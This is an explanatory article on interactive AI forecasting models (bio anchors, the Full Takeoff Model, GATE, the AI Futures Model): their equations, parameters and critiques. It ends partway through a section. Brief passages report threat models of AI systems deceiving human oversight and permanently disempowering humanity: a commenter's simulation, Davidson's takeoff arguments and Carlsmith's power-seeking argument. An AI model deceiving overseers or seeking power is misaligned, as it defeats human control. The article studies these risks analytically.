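# Interactive public models that let critics substitute their own AI risk assumptions

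## What are these models, and why put them online?

An interactive AI risk model is a web page that uses a set of equations to compute a result from a visitor's assumptions about artificial intelligence. The result might be the year in which AI could do most human work, the growth rate of the world economy, or the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential). Researchers have published a handful of these tools since 2020. Most began as the calculations behind a long written report. Their makers put the calculations online so that readers who disagreed could change the numbers.

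### A model in two lines

The parts are easiest to see in a model much smaller than any real one. Suppose that an AI system can now complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, that this length doubles every 6 months, and that AI will be able to replace a researcher once it can complete tasks of 2,048 hours, about a working year. All three figures are invented. Then:

`doublings needed = log2(2,048 / 16) = 7`
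`date = today + 7 × 6 months`

Counting from January 2027, the answer is July 2030.

The three figures are the model's parameters, the numbers a user can change. The two lines are its structure, the equations and steps, which are normally fixed. A playground is a web page where anyone can change the parameters and see the new result. The default values are the ones it shows before the user changes anything, and they are not always the makers' best guess. One example is *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. By default, it assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch calls this unrealistic and advises against reading the outputs as precise predictions.

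Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result moves when one input changes. In the toy model, doubling the starting level to 32 hours brings the date forward by 6 months, while halving the doubling time brings it forward by 21, so the doubling time is the more important input to argue about. Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together. A computer runs the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range, and reports the spread of results. If the starting level lies anywhere from 8 to 32 hours and the doubling time anywhere from 3 to 12 months, the wait comes out between a year and a half and eight years. Epoch AI did the same on a larger scale for the Full Takeoff Model, drawing 10,000 samples of the parameter values, as described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. It also ran a separate simulation with more aggressive assumptions about the computing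 power that full automation requires, and a sensitivity analysis that it describes as superficial.

### Four ways to disagree

A critic of such a model can do four different things, and they are not equally easy.

1. Change a value. The critic thinks that the doubling time is 12 months, types 12, and reads off January 2034.
2. Switch a component off. Some tools have optional parts. GATE has one for investor uncertainty, which limits large early investments, and one for research whose benefits spill over to competitors.
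3. Edit the code. Epoch keeps the Full Takeoff Model in a public repository, so a programmer can alter the equations. In the toy model a critic might make each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The seven doublings then take about 31 months, not 42, and even an unlimited number of them would take only 60.
4. Reject the structure. The critic denies that the quantity in the model is the one that matters, or that it will go on behaving in any regular way, and no new value or rewritten equation will satisfy them.

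The maker partly decides where one ends and the next begins. If a playground has a setting for the shape of the curve, the code edit above becomes a change of value, which people who cannot program can make. It is harder to accommodate critics who reject the structure. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated when human-level AI would arrive from the computing power it would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for many years, objected to the whole method because he expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. A critic cannot express that objection with a slider for the rate of progress.

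### The tools so far

- 2020: Cotra's "biological anchors" report, with widgets that let readers substitute their own estimates.
- 2022: Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, at first only as a written report.
- 2023: the Full Takeoff Model, by Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy with code by Epoch AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating work to far exceeding human ability.
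- 2023: a version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams, with a slider for each of the six probabilities.
- March 2025: GATE.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, whose makers also released the code for their forecast of its dates.
- December 2025: the AI Futures Model, from the same team.

Squiggle and Guesstimate are general tools that people use to build their own models. Squiggle is a small programming language for uncertain estimates, and Guesstimate is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges.

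### The case for publishing

Epoch says it released GATE as an interactive tool to make the key assumptions explicit, which it hopes will lead to "a more transparent debate about the economic impacts of AI". The AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants, says in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it based only some of the parameter values on data and chose the others by intuition. It tells readers, "If you disagree with our guesses, you can change them above." In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post for an earlier scenario, the group said it hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible "or at least get people talking specifics about why they disagree".

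The best worked example of the benefit so far comes from the oldest tool. Cotra's method resembles the two-line model. She estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and how fast effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) was growing, then worked out when the two would meet. Her answer centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 essay, traces the error using a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with data from Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had both come close on spending and the price of computing. But they assumed that software efficiency improved by about 30% a year, while Epoch's data put it at about 200%. Together with some smaller underestimates, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had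 assumed. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes roughly 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

That is a real success for explicit modelling, because nobody can recompute a hunch. But it is weaker evidence that sharing a model leads *critics* to the assumption that matters. Cotra had flagged the weak spot herself in 2020, when the widgets were already available. She wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and added "I expect many readers will want to change my assumptions here". Yet various critics criticised the anchors, which looked strange (one counted the computation in all the animal brains in evolutionary history) but turn out to matter little. The estimate barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, the human brain. A few readers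 did better. The blogger Nostalgebraist questioned the algorithmic forecast, almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that progress would be faster, and complained that the model used single fixed values where it needed distributions. Five years of data eventually settled the matter.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen discussed AI risk on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's podcast. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, reposted the show's summary, according to which people who think AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes the passage that caused a stir. Cowen had asked well-informed people for any mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end, and concluded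 that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He said "Show us your models", pointing out that for COVID and climate change anyone can look at the models, decide whether to like them, and see how they fare against data.

He wanted both visible assumptions and a test against data, and a web page with sliders provides only the visible assumptions. The existing tools weren't quite what he had in mind either. Cotra's and Davidson's models were already public, but they deal with when powerful AI arrives and how fast it improves, and neither models AI killing people.

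One commenter on the post had built a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human aims, then rapidly become less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds human oversight. The commenter sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not evidence. Another commenter thought any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which technical path AI will take or what preferences it would end up with. A third pointed to Carlsmith's argument but doubted that Cowen would like it.

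Carlsmith's argument is a chain of questions, each answered by assuming particular answers to the earlier ones. The user supplies six probabilities and multiplies them. Joe Brenton, who had opened a prediction market on whether Cowen would concede by October 2023 that a model existed, suggested that the Analytica version might settle whether this counts as a model. *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, a log of his forum exchanges, includes the answer of Samuel Dylan Martin, who worked on that version. Martin thought it plausibly was a model of how the world is supposed to end, since it runs through causal steps and a detailed technical model could supply some of the inputs. He thought expert judgment was the right tool for the political steps; nobody has an equation for the chance of a war over Taiwan, and few people consider that a flaw in the study of war. The reply was that an economist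 would not count a survey of opinions as a model, however carefully the answers are multiplied. An economist wants a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators and the AI systems themselves, from which behaviour follows.

Both sides have a point, depending on how the model is used. Someone who gives each of the six steps 80% gets 26%, and someone who gives each 60% gets about 5%. The chain helps them find where they disagree, whether the gap comes from modest differences that compound, as it does here, or from a single step. But the result depends only on the probabilities they enter, so as evidence about the world it is only as good as the judgment behind them, and Cowen's objection is right about that use.

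Cowen still held this view in 2025, when a physicist who blogs as titotal used the public code of the *AI 2027* forecast to write a long critique of it. Cowen took the episode as vindication of his claim that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that this was the review, since a published model had drawn a detailed, competent critique and its makers were improving it in response. That is fair in this case, but less reassuring for models that nobody famous promotes, because titotal admitted to having been ready to ignore the forecast until a video about it drew millions of views.

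### Two expectations

The makers hope that people who share a model will find the crux of their disagreement, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The opposing prediction is that each side will adjust the model until it gives the answer they started with, since a model with enough free parameters can produce almost any answer.

The toy model shows how easily people can choose assumptions that produce a chart matching what they already expect. Someone who expects the researcher-replacing system in January 2029 can set the doubling time to about 3.4 months, and someone who expects it in January 2051 can set it to about 41 months. Still, both learn that their disagreement about the date depends on whether task lengths double every few months or every few years, which they could check by the end of 2027.

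The check works only if sceptics cannot keep their conclusion by changing another parameter. If a sceptic accepts the 6-month doubling time but keeps the 2051 date by raising the target, the model needs 48 doublings, which implies a target task of about 500 billion years. No one would defend that number, so the sceptic has to change the date or reject the model's structure, most likely by denying that the doublings will continue at a steady pace. A two-line model leaves few other inputs to adjust. In a model with dozens of parameters, many of them guesses, a user can spread the adjustment over ten inputs without entering any figure that looks absurd.

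Three kinds of observation would support the makers' hope. People on opposite sides might name the same crux, preferably before hearing each other's answer. Their estimates might move after they work through a model, by more than the news of the period explains. Or makers might revise a model because a critic found a fault in it. *AI 2027* shows why the reasons for a change need checking. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 within months of publication, but he did so because of events, not in response to titotal's criticism. A revision by his colleague Eli Lifland is better evidence. The original forecast assumed that each doubling of task length would take exactly 10% less time than the one before, with no uncertainty range, although this was among the most influential numbers in the model. Titotal objected, and Lifland's newer version allows for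 uncertainty in the figure.

The rival expectation would gain support if users' results matched what they already believed, if users conceded a point on one parameter and then offset it with another, or if critics built their own tools instead of adjusting the existing one. *Technology Future Index*, a personal dashboard with four preset futures and sliders for the visitor's opinions, is a small example of the last. Its introduction presents it as a way to push back on "doomer stories like AI2027" and to picture the "incredible economic growth" to come, so visitors learn the conclusion before they move a slider. It is one enthusiast's page and is weak evidence about anyone else.

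Both sides may also name the same crux without either changing its view. That could mean that the model correctly identified the disagreement but the evidence to settle it does not exist yet, as was the case in 2020 for Cotra's assumptions about algorithmic progress. It could equally mean that the crux was only the most respectable-sounding of several reasons for disagreeing. Telling these apart requires a record of what people believed before they used the model, what they changed in it, and what they believed afterwards.

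## What can a reader change in the models of takeoff and economic growth?

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both extend Cotra's method by modeling the period before human-level AI, when AI can already do part of the world's work and that work helps to fund or design better AI. The toy model has three inputs, while the Full Takeoff Model has 16 main parameters and about 50 minor ones, and GATE has 35 plus three optional components.

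### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how many years will pass between AI that can "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made it a priority. A cognitive task is any part of a job that people do with the brain or could do remotely, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the repair. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as automated driving might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He estimates that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

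The calculation begins with the effective compute in the largest training run, the process that fits an AI system to data:

`effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent`

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Takeoff time is then a distance divided by a speed:

`years = gap in effective compute / yearly growth in effective compute`

The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI (here, AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks) than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, and he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

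His longer *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example with a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30% a year, computation per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. These rates add up to 110%, so with continuous compounding effective compute triples every year and the crossing takes about 13 years. Cotra and Davidson got software efficiency more wrong than any other input. If only that input changes, and it triples every year, which is close to Epoch's later data, the total rises to 180% and the crossing takes less than eight years.

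In the full model these growth rates change over time, because each part of the process affects the others:

1. Investment buys compute. Spending on chips rises, and rises faster after a "wake-up" date at which investors notice AI's economic potential. Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. That share grows quickly at first and then runs out of room, so in a simple version of the model effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year early on and by 0.4 later.
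2. Research raises efficiency. Hardware and software improve in proportion to the growth of all the research done so far: `growth of efficiency = r × growth of cumulative research`. For hardware, r is about 5, so doubling the cumulative research gives about five doublings of efficiency. A constant research budget still gives slower and slower progress, because the total takes longer to double each time.
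3. Effective compute sets the share of tasks that AI can do. Davidson fixes the amounts needed for 20% and for 100% and interpolates between them.
4. Automation feeds back. AI replaces human labour in producing goods, in hardware research and in software research. Higher output pays for more chips, and faster research makes each chip do more.

Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the last step as three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. They belong to a family that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. In a simplified form, labour on many tasks combines like this:

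`combined labour = (average over tasks of input^ρ)^(1/ρ)`

When ρ is negative, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the gains from the tasks it can do, which economists call a Baumol effect. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation for GATE, unlimited labour on a third of the tasks multiplies the total by only 2.25 at that value. Physical equipment is also a bottleneck. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if the world's machines and technology stayed the same.

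### Where the three years come from

Davidson's summary shows how the answer moved as he added parts, which helps a critic more than the final number does.

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by speed, without AI automation | 8 |
| Full model, without AI automation | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automation | 5 |
| Monte Carlo median, with automation equally hard everywhere | 4 |
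| Monte Carlo median, where AI research may be easier to automate | 3 |

The feedback from automation shortens takeoff from twelve years to five. Someone who expects a takeoff of a decade or more, and accepts the other settings, therefore disagrees with Davidson mostly about how much partly capable AI speeds up research and attracts money. The further fall to four years occurs because the Monte Carlo simulation excludes combinations in which AGI needs little compute but the gap below that requirement is large, since a small requirement leaves no room for a large gap.

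The simulations vary widely around the three-year median, with a tenth finishing in under 0.8 years and a tenth taking longer than 12.5. When Davidson measures takeoff from the automation of 20% of AI research, rather than 20% of the general economy, the median is 4.3 years. He then uses his own judgment to adjust the results for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in capability and delays in putting AI to use. His personal median is also three years, but he gives a 10% chance to a takeoff of more than twenty. The model's website later listed a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, compared with 2043 in his summary.

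Among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain, Davidson ranks the gap between the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and the compute needed to train AGI second only to the AGI requirement itself. His evidence for the size of the gap is thin, as he acknowledges. AI plainly could not yet do 20% of cognitive work, so the starting point had to lie some way above the largest training run at the time, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations. His median for AGI was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, so the gap could not exceed twelve orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability, among animals and among humans, suggest a small gap. The gap is large if AGI has to learn tasks that take months while AI can do simpler work after learning from tasks that take seconds.

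The inputs also interact in ways that are hard to guess without running the model. If the requirement for AGI is fixed, a narrower gap shortens the takeoff but delays AGI, because the AI systems that would have helped with research arrive later. Davidson found that shortening the takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years. He also found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless he assumed that AGI would have needed at least 10^38 operations with 2020 algorithms, a hundred times his median. A sceptic who wants the model to produce a slow takeoff can enter that value, but would then need to defend it.

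### How GATE works

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) is an integrated assessment model with three modules. Models of this type are best known from climate economics, where they link emissions to growth. Epoch AI built GATE partly to explain AI development to economists and economic constraints to AI researchers.

The compute module turns money into effective compute. Hardware efficiency H grows according to

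`growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ`

and software efficiency follows an equation of the same form. The exponent φ captures ideas becoming harder to find, λ captures researchers getting in one another's way, and θ matches the equation to today's growth. A braking factor then reduces growth to zero as efficiency nears a ceiling.

Long-run results depend largely on the ratio λ/φ, the return to research. If spending grows at a steady 10% a year, efficiency eventually grows at roughly 10% times that ratio. The default return for hardware, taken from Davidson, is 5.2, which gives about 52% a year, and the default for software is 1.25, which gives about 12%. Software efficiency starts out growing at 70% a year, so spending on software research would have to grow by more than 50% a year to sustain that pace. Epoch notes that returns above 1 can produce runaway growth, while returns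 below 1 make progress slow down even as spending rises. It cites estimates for software ranging from 0.5 to 3, so a reader can choose a value on either side of 1 and stay within the published estimates.

Buying chips in a hurry is expensive in GATE. The adjustment cost formula, with x as new chips in a year divided by the existing stock, is

`cost multiple = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)`

with defaults of 2 years for a and 4 for χ. Adding 30% to the stock, just enough to replace the chips that wear out each year, costs about 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as many chips as already exist costs ten times the normal price. There is also a ceiling from waste heat.

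The automation module converts training compute into the share of all economic tasks that AI can automate. Below a threshold, more compute automates nothing further. Above it, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100% at 10^36.5 operations. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by letting an AI system compute for longer when it runs. Increasing this runtime compute a hundredfold has the same effect as increasing training compute tenfold, and by default it can substitute for at most about a 300-fold increase in training compute. Replacing one worker takes from 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task to 10^24 on the hardest. The computing power that Epoch assumes for the start of 2025, 10^28 operations a year, could support only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks.

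In the production module, human and AI labour combine across tasks through the same kind of formula that Davidson used, with ρ at −0.65. The result, T, then combines with ordinary capital, K:

`world output = T^0.65 × K^0.35`

In the model, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks. A user can add a factor in fixed supply, such as land, though its default weight is zero.

An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximise a typical household's welfare over all future years. The default discount rate is 5% a year, and another parameter sets how reluctant the household is to give up consumption now for more later. Unless the user switches on uncertainty, the planner knows in advance that every task will eventually be automatable. An optimisation program searches for the best plan because the equations cannot be solved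 by hand.

### What differs

In the Full Takeoff Model, the user enters how fast investment rises before and after the wake-up. In GATE, the planner chooses investment, so a user who thinks investors will be cautious cannot directly enter a lower path for AI spending. They have to change what investors believe, how much they value the future, or how much a rapid expansion costs.

The models also differ in how automation speeds up research. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI does some of the research itself, whereas in GATE research depends on spending, so automation speeds it up by making the world richer. GATE therefore excludes an outcome that many AI researchers consider important, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without much new hardware or general economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, say that such rapid software improvement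 could occur in GATE only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, above 1,000% a year. A reader who expects that outcome can raise the return to software research in the Full Takeoff Model but has to reject part of GATE's structure.

GATE covers physical tasks as well as mental ones, but it doesn't account for having to build robots for the physical ones. It also leaves out improvements in technologies other than AI. Epoch says the first omission makes GATE's growth figures too high and the second makes them too low.

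### The inputs

The two models are most sensitive to nearly the same inputs. According to Epoch, the ones that matter most in GATE are the compute needed for full automation, the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research.

| Input | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation, in operations | 10^36 (2020 algorithms) | 10^36.5, range 10^33 to 10^41 |
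| Gap between 20% and 100% | 4 orders of magnitude, range 1 to 8 | 55% of the distance from the largest run of 2024, about 6 orders |
| Return to hardware research | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Return to software research | about 0.8 to 5 | 1.25, range 0.5 to 3 |
| Bottlenecks between tasks (ρ) | −0.5 | −0.65, range −5 to −0.2 |
| Investment | growth rates before and after wake-up | planner's choice, through discounting and adjustment costs |

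The remaining inputs in GATE include starting values (world output, workers, chips, research budgets), physical limits, population growth and the rate at which capital wears out. The Full Takeoff Model also has a penalty for putting many researchers on the same problem. Its playground offers presets such as "best guess" and "conservative". In 2023, the conservative preset removed the burst of progress near full automation.

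The figures in the first row are similar, but they don't independently confirm each other because both come from Cotra's anchors. How much the requirement matters depends on how fast effective compute grows. Epoch's range for the requirement spans eight orders of magnitude. Effective compute would take about 14 years to cross that range if it grew 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra and Davidson assumed, and about eight years at the 10.7-fold rate in Epoch's later data. Faster growth therefore makes the dispute over anchors less important, though it does not settle it.

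Readers who disagree with GATE's default rate of software progress can also change it. Epoch's researchers had estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles every eight months. For GATE they chose a doubling every 16 months, reasonably judging that progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks.

GATE poses an extra difficulty for critics because its optimisation program can fail for some combinations of inputs. Epoch AI warns of this and suggests changing the values slightly to see whether a strange result persists. Someone who enters unusual assumptions and gets an implausible curve may not know whether the assumptions or the program caused it. Epoch AI got extensive reviews from the economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, but most visitors to the web page lack their preparation.

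### What happens when people change the numbers

The AI Futures Project compared the Full Takeoff Model with GATE when it published its own model, which tracks AI's progress on benchmark tasks. It reported that the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's settings and predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms, while GATE predicts 2034 with its median settings. The 2040 figure probably comes from a single run with Davidson's best guesses, which would explain why it differs from the Monte Carlo median of 2043. In both this comparison and Crox's update, new measurements moved the predicted date about a decade earlier without a change to the model's structure.

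GATE's results depend on its assumptions, so Epoch does not present 2034 as its own forecast. The default run also starts from an economy that differs from the real one, as the growth figures show.

Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho, a researcher at Epoch, used GATE to examine a dispute about growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years. Others think AI could produce "explosive" growth, above 30% a year worldwide. With the default settings, GATE gives growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and above 30% a year when that share is somewhere between 50% and 70%. It also gives 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

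They then switched on all three optional components, with these settings:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less. Epoch calls this the R&D wedge, and the run used a value of 10.
- Investors give a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, and a 50% chance that it can automate all of them.
- Workers cannot move out of the tasks that AI takes over.

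When AI could do 40% of tasks, growth still reached 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fast-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth became explosive around full automation. Even with much more severe bottlenecks between tasks, there was usually a large acceleration. None of the reported runs comes close to Acemoglu's estimate.

The table below gives world output as a multiple of its level without AI, calculated from GATE's production function. It assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks and a fixed stock of capital. The calculation leaves out investment and timing, so it illustrates the effect of the settings and does not reproduce a GATE run.

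| Share of tasks automated | Default ρ, workers move freely | Default ρ, workers cannot move | ρ = −5, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.09 |
| 80% | 14 | 5 | 1.23 |

A reader can get a small gain in output by assuming that AI automates few tasks. With the default ρ and mobile workers, a 2% gain corresponds to AI taking over only about 1% of tasks. A reader can also set ρ at the extreme end of Epoch's range and keep workers where they are, in which case AI could automate half of all tasks and raise output by only 9%. Neither column's assumptions prevent explosive growth if AI goes on to automate every task, because no human task is then left to slow the rest. That is why severe bottlenecks had so little effect in the published runs. The result depends mainly on the assumption that every task will soon become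 automatable with enough compute.

GATE lets a user drop that assumption indirectly. The investor uncertainty component takes a list of possible limits on automation, with a probability for each, and always treats the highest limit as the true one. A user who believes that automation stops at 20% must therefore make 20% the highest limit on the list. The rule by which investors update these probabilities is fixed and a little odd. In Epoch's example, investors give 50% to a limit of half of tasks, 30% to a limit of 80% and 20% to no limit. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they split the discarded 50% evenly between the other two possibilities, giving 55% and 45%. Standard probability theory would keep their original ratio, giving 60% and 40%.

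The default run has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output and far more than it actually invested. For comparison, the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres was considered an enormous commitment. The wedge alone barely changes the model's figure, and adding investor uncertainty lowers it only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, including that investors fear future regulation or taxes, that they tend to conform, and that GATE is wrong in ways that investors can see. They conclude that the result should count as at least some evidence that the world invests too little. That seems generous to the model. Such a large error in the only year that can be checked so far more likely means that something in the model's structure is wrong, which also casts doubt on its growth rates because they depend on the same planner's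 choices.

GATE's developers had expected the optional components to limit growth more than those components did, and they came to think explosive growth possible in a wider range of circumstances. They now find it hard to defend high confidence in either direction, and say that criticism from both sides supports this. Economists complain that GATE ignores slow adoption, robotics and market power, while some AI researchers find it far too conservative. But criticism from both sides does not show that a model is close to the truth, since both sets of critics could be right about different omissions.

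They themselves also raise the worry about predetermined answers. The more bottlenecks they added to bring the results closer to what seemed plausible, the more they would be forcing the model towards "a particular desired outcome", so they left the components off by default.

### Are the playgrounds still online?

The Full Takeoff Model's website still offered its playground in April 2026, three years after release. GATE's playground appears to have been available for less time. Epoch's 2025 paper gives an address for a "sandbox", and an older version of the documentation invites readers to use the playground and report bugs. The GATE page still mentioned the playground in July 2026 but no longer did by August. Epoch AI now describes the documentation as a companion to the paper and does not link to a tool, although the acknowledgements still thank the people who built one. The tool may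 still exist, but a new reader would have no obvious way to find it.

Epoch may have moved on from GATE. In a January report on its work, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation that it knew of, but said it still needed to be calibrated with real-world data. In the same report, Epoch announced a plan for a different interactive model, which would extrapolate trends in revenue and compute over the next few years.

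Losing the playground matters more for GATE than it would for the Full Takeoff Model, whose simpler core a reader can approximate with a pocket calculator. A reader can find GATE's assumptions in its published equations and defaults, but without the playground, seeing the effect of changing one requires running an optimisation over every future year.

### Do they include a risk of catastrophe?

Neither model returns a probability of catastrophe. The Full Takeoff Model gives dates, the length of the takeoff, compute and world output. GATE gives output, consumption, investment, compute and the share of tasks automated. Davidson says his framework can predict when AI could automate 30% of research or when growth reaches 30% a year, but cannot predict that AI becomes superhuman at deception or that "AI kills us all if it's not aligned".

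Outside the equations, he does argue that a shorter takeoff is more dangerous, because it leaves less time to notice warning signs and to do safety research on systems resembling the dangerous ones, and makes it more likely that one group gains decisive power. He also believes that AI able to do all cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. But two people could agree on every parameter, get the same three-year takeoff from the model, and still disagree greatly about whether such an AI would want to.

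GATE gives users even less room to enter their views on catastrophic risk. It assumes that the household will go on consuming forever. A user could imitate a constant yearly risk of extinction by raising the discount rate, since a 2% chance each year of losing all later consumption has much the same effect on the model's planner as two extra percentage points of discounting. The planner would then invest less in distant benefits. But the risk would be the same whether AI was weak or powerful, and it would not appear in the results. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the case for more investment must be weighed against AI's harms to others, which GATE does not include. A reader worried about catastrophe and one who expects AI to be safe can therefore enter identical numbers and get identical results.

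## How does the AI Futures Model turn a reader's assumptions into dates?

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both took the compute needed for full automation from Cotra's anchors. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published on 31 December 2025, instead gets this requirement from a trend in the tasks that AI systems can already complete, and then simulates AI taking over AI research. It produces dates at which AI reaches certain abilities, but no probability of catastrophe. It also produces no growth rate, because it leaves out the wider economy.

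The trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and built an alternative with eight.

### Three stages

The same equations run from start to finish, but the makers divide the simulated future at two milestones.

1. Automating coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. More exactly, if someone dropped it into the company today, it would be as productive alone as the human coders are without AI, while using at most 5% of the company's compute.
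2. Automating research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the company's best researcher and which makes human researchers obsolete.
3. Self-improvement. AI now does all the research on AI software. The later milestones are TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is as far above the best humans as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

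The definition of an Automated Coder limits compute, so an AI that could do all the coding only at a prohibitive cost would not count. The model's date can therefore fall years after the first expensive demonstration. The makers also warn that their translation from research ability to general ability is very rough.

### From task lengths to an Automated Coder

Progress again depends on effective compute (E), here training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S). The model links E to coding ability through METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability (the model uses 80%). The makers first run the model as if only humans did research, to estimate the effective compute at each recent date. They use these estimates to convert the horizon's trend over time into a trend over effective compute, then extend it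 to the horizon that the user thinks an Automated Coder needs. The full simulation then calculates when E reaches the level required for that horizon, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI speeding up research.

As in the two-line model, the dates depend heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the last. Kokotajlo argues that doublings must eventually shorten. A one-month horizon, on the natural reading, means a company should hire a human for tasks much longer than a month. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. Readers who reject this argument can choose an exponential trend, or one in which doublings get harder.

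The table shows how long it would take to reach an Automated Coder under each choice. The calculations assume a horizon of half an hour today, a first doubling that takes 5.5 months, steady growth in effective compute and no help from AI.

| Each doubling takes | Target: 3 working years | Target: 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 42 months | 48 months |
| the same time | 75 months | 104 months |
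| 5% more time than the last | 103 months | 167 months |

If two readers both assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, their dates can be just six months apart even when their targets differ by a factor of forty. If they assume a constant doubling time, the same difference in targets puts their dates two and a half years apart.

### From coding to research effort

Before the Automated Coder arrives, AI can do only some coding tasks. The share it can do rises along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of E increases. By default the curve levels off at 105%, a figure Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. The makers chose a ceiling above 100% so that AI could eventually do all coding. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would always stay better at some important coding tasks.

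Human and AI coders then combine across tasks through the kind of formula that Davidson used:

`coding labour L = (average over tasks of (human labour + η × AI compute)^ρ)^(1/ρ)`

Here η is how much coding a unit of compute produces on a given task. It is zero until AI can do the task and grows afterwards. The makers set ρ at −2, compared with Davidson's −0.5, so the tasks left to humans limit the total more. With unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks and all the humans on the other half, L rises 2.8-fold. Extra coders get in one another's way, so the makers take roughly the square root of L, which reduces the gain to 1.7-fold.

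Coding alone produces no discoveries, because somebody has to run the experiments. The next formula combines the two:

`experiment throughput X = (α × (experiment compute^0.65)^ρx + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρx)^(1/ρx)`

The weight α sets the relative importance of compute. The median value of ρx is −0.155, which makes coding labour and compute weak complements, so increasing only one of them helps until the benefit eventually runs out. With the exponent of 0.65, ten times the compute is worth about 4.5 times as much. Much of this rests on judgment about situations nobody has seen. For example, the makers' 90% range for how much faster research would go with infinite coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

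Research taste multiplies the value of those experiments:

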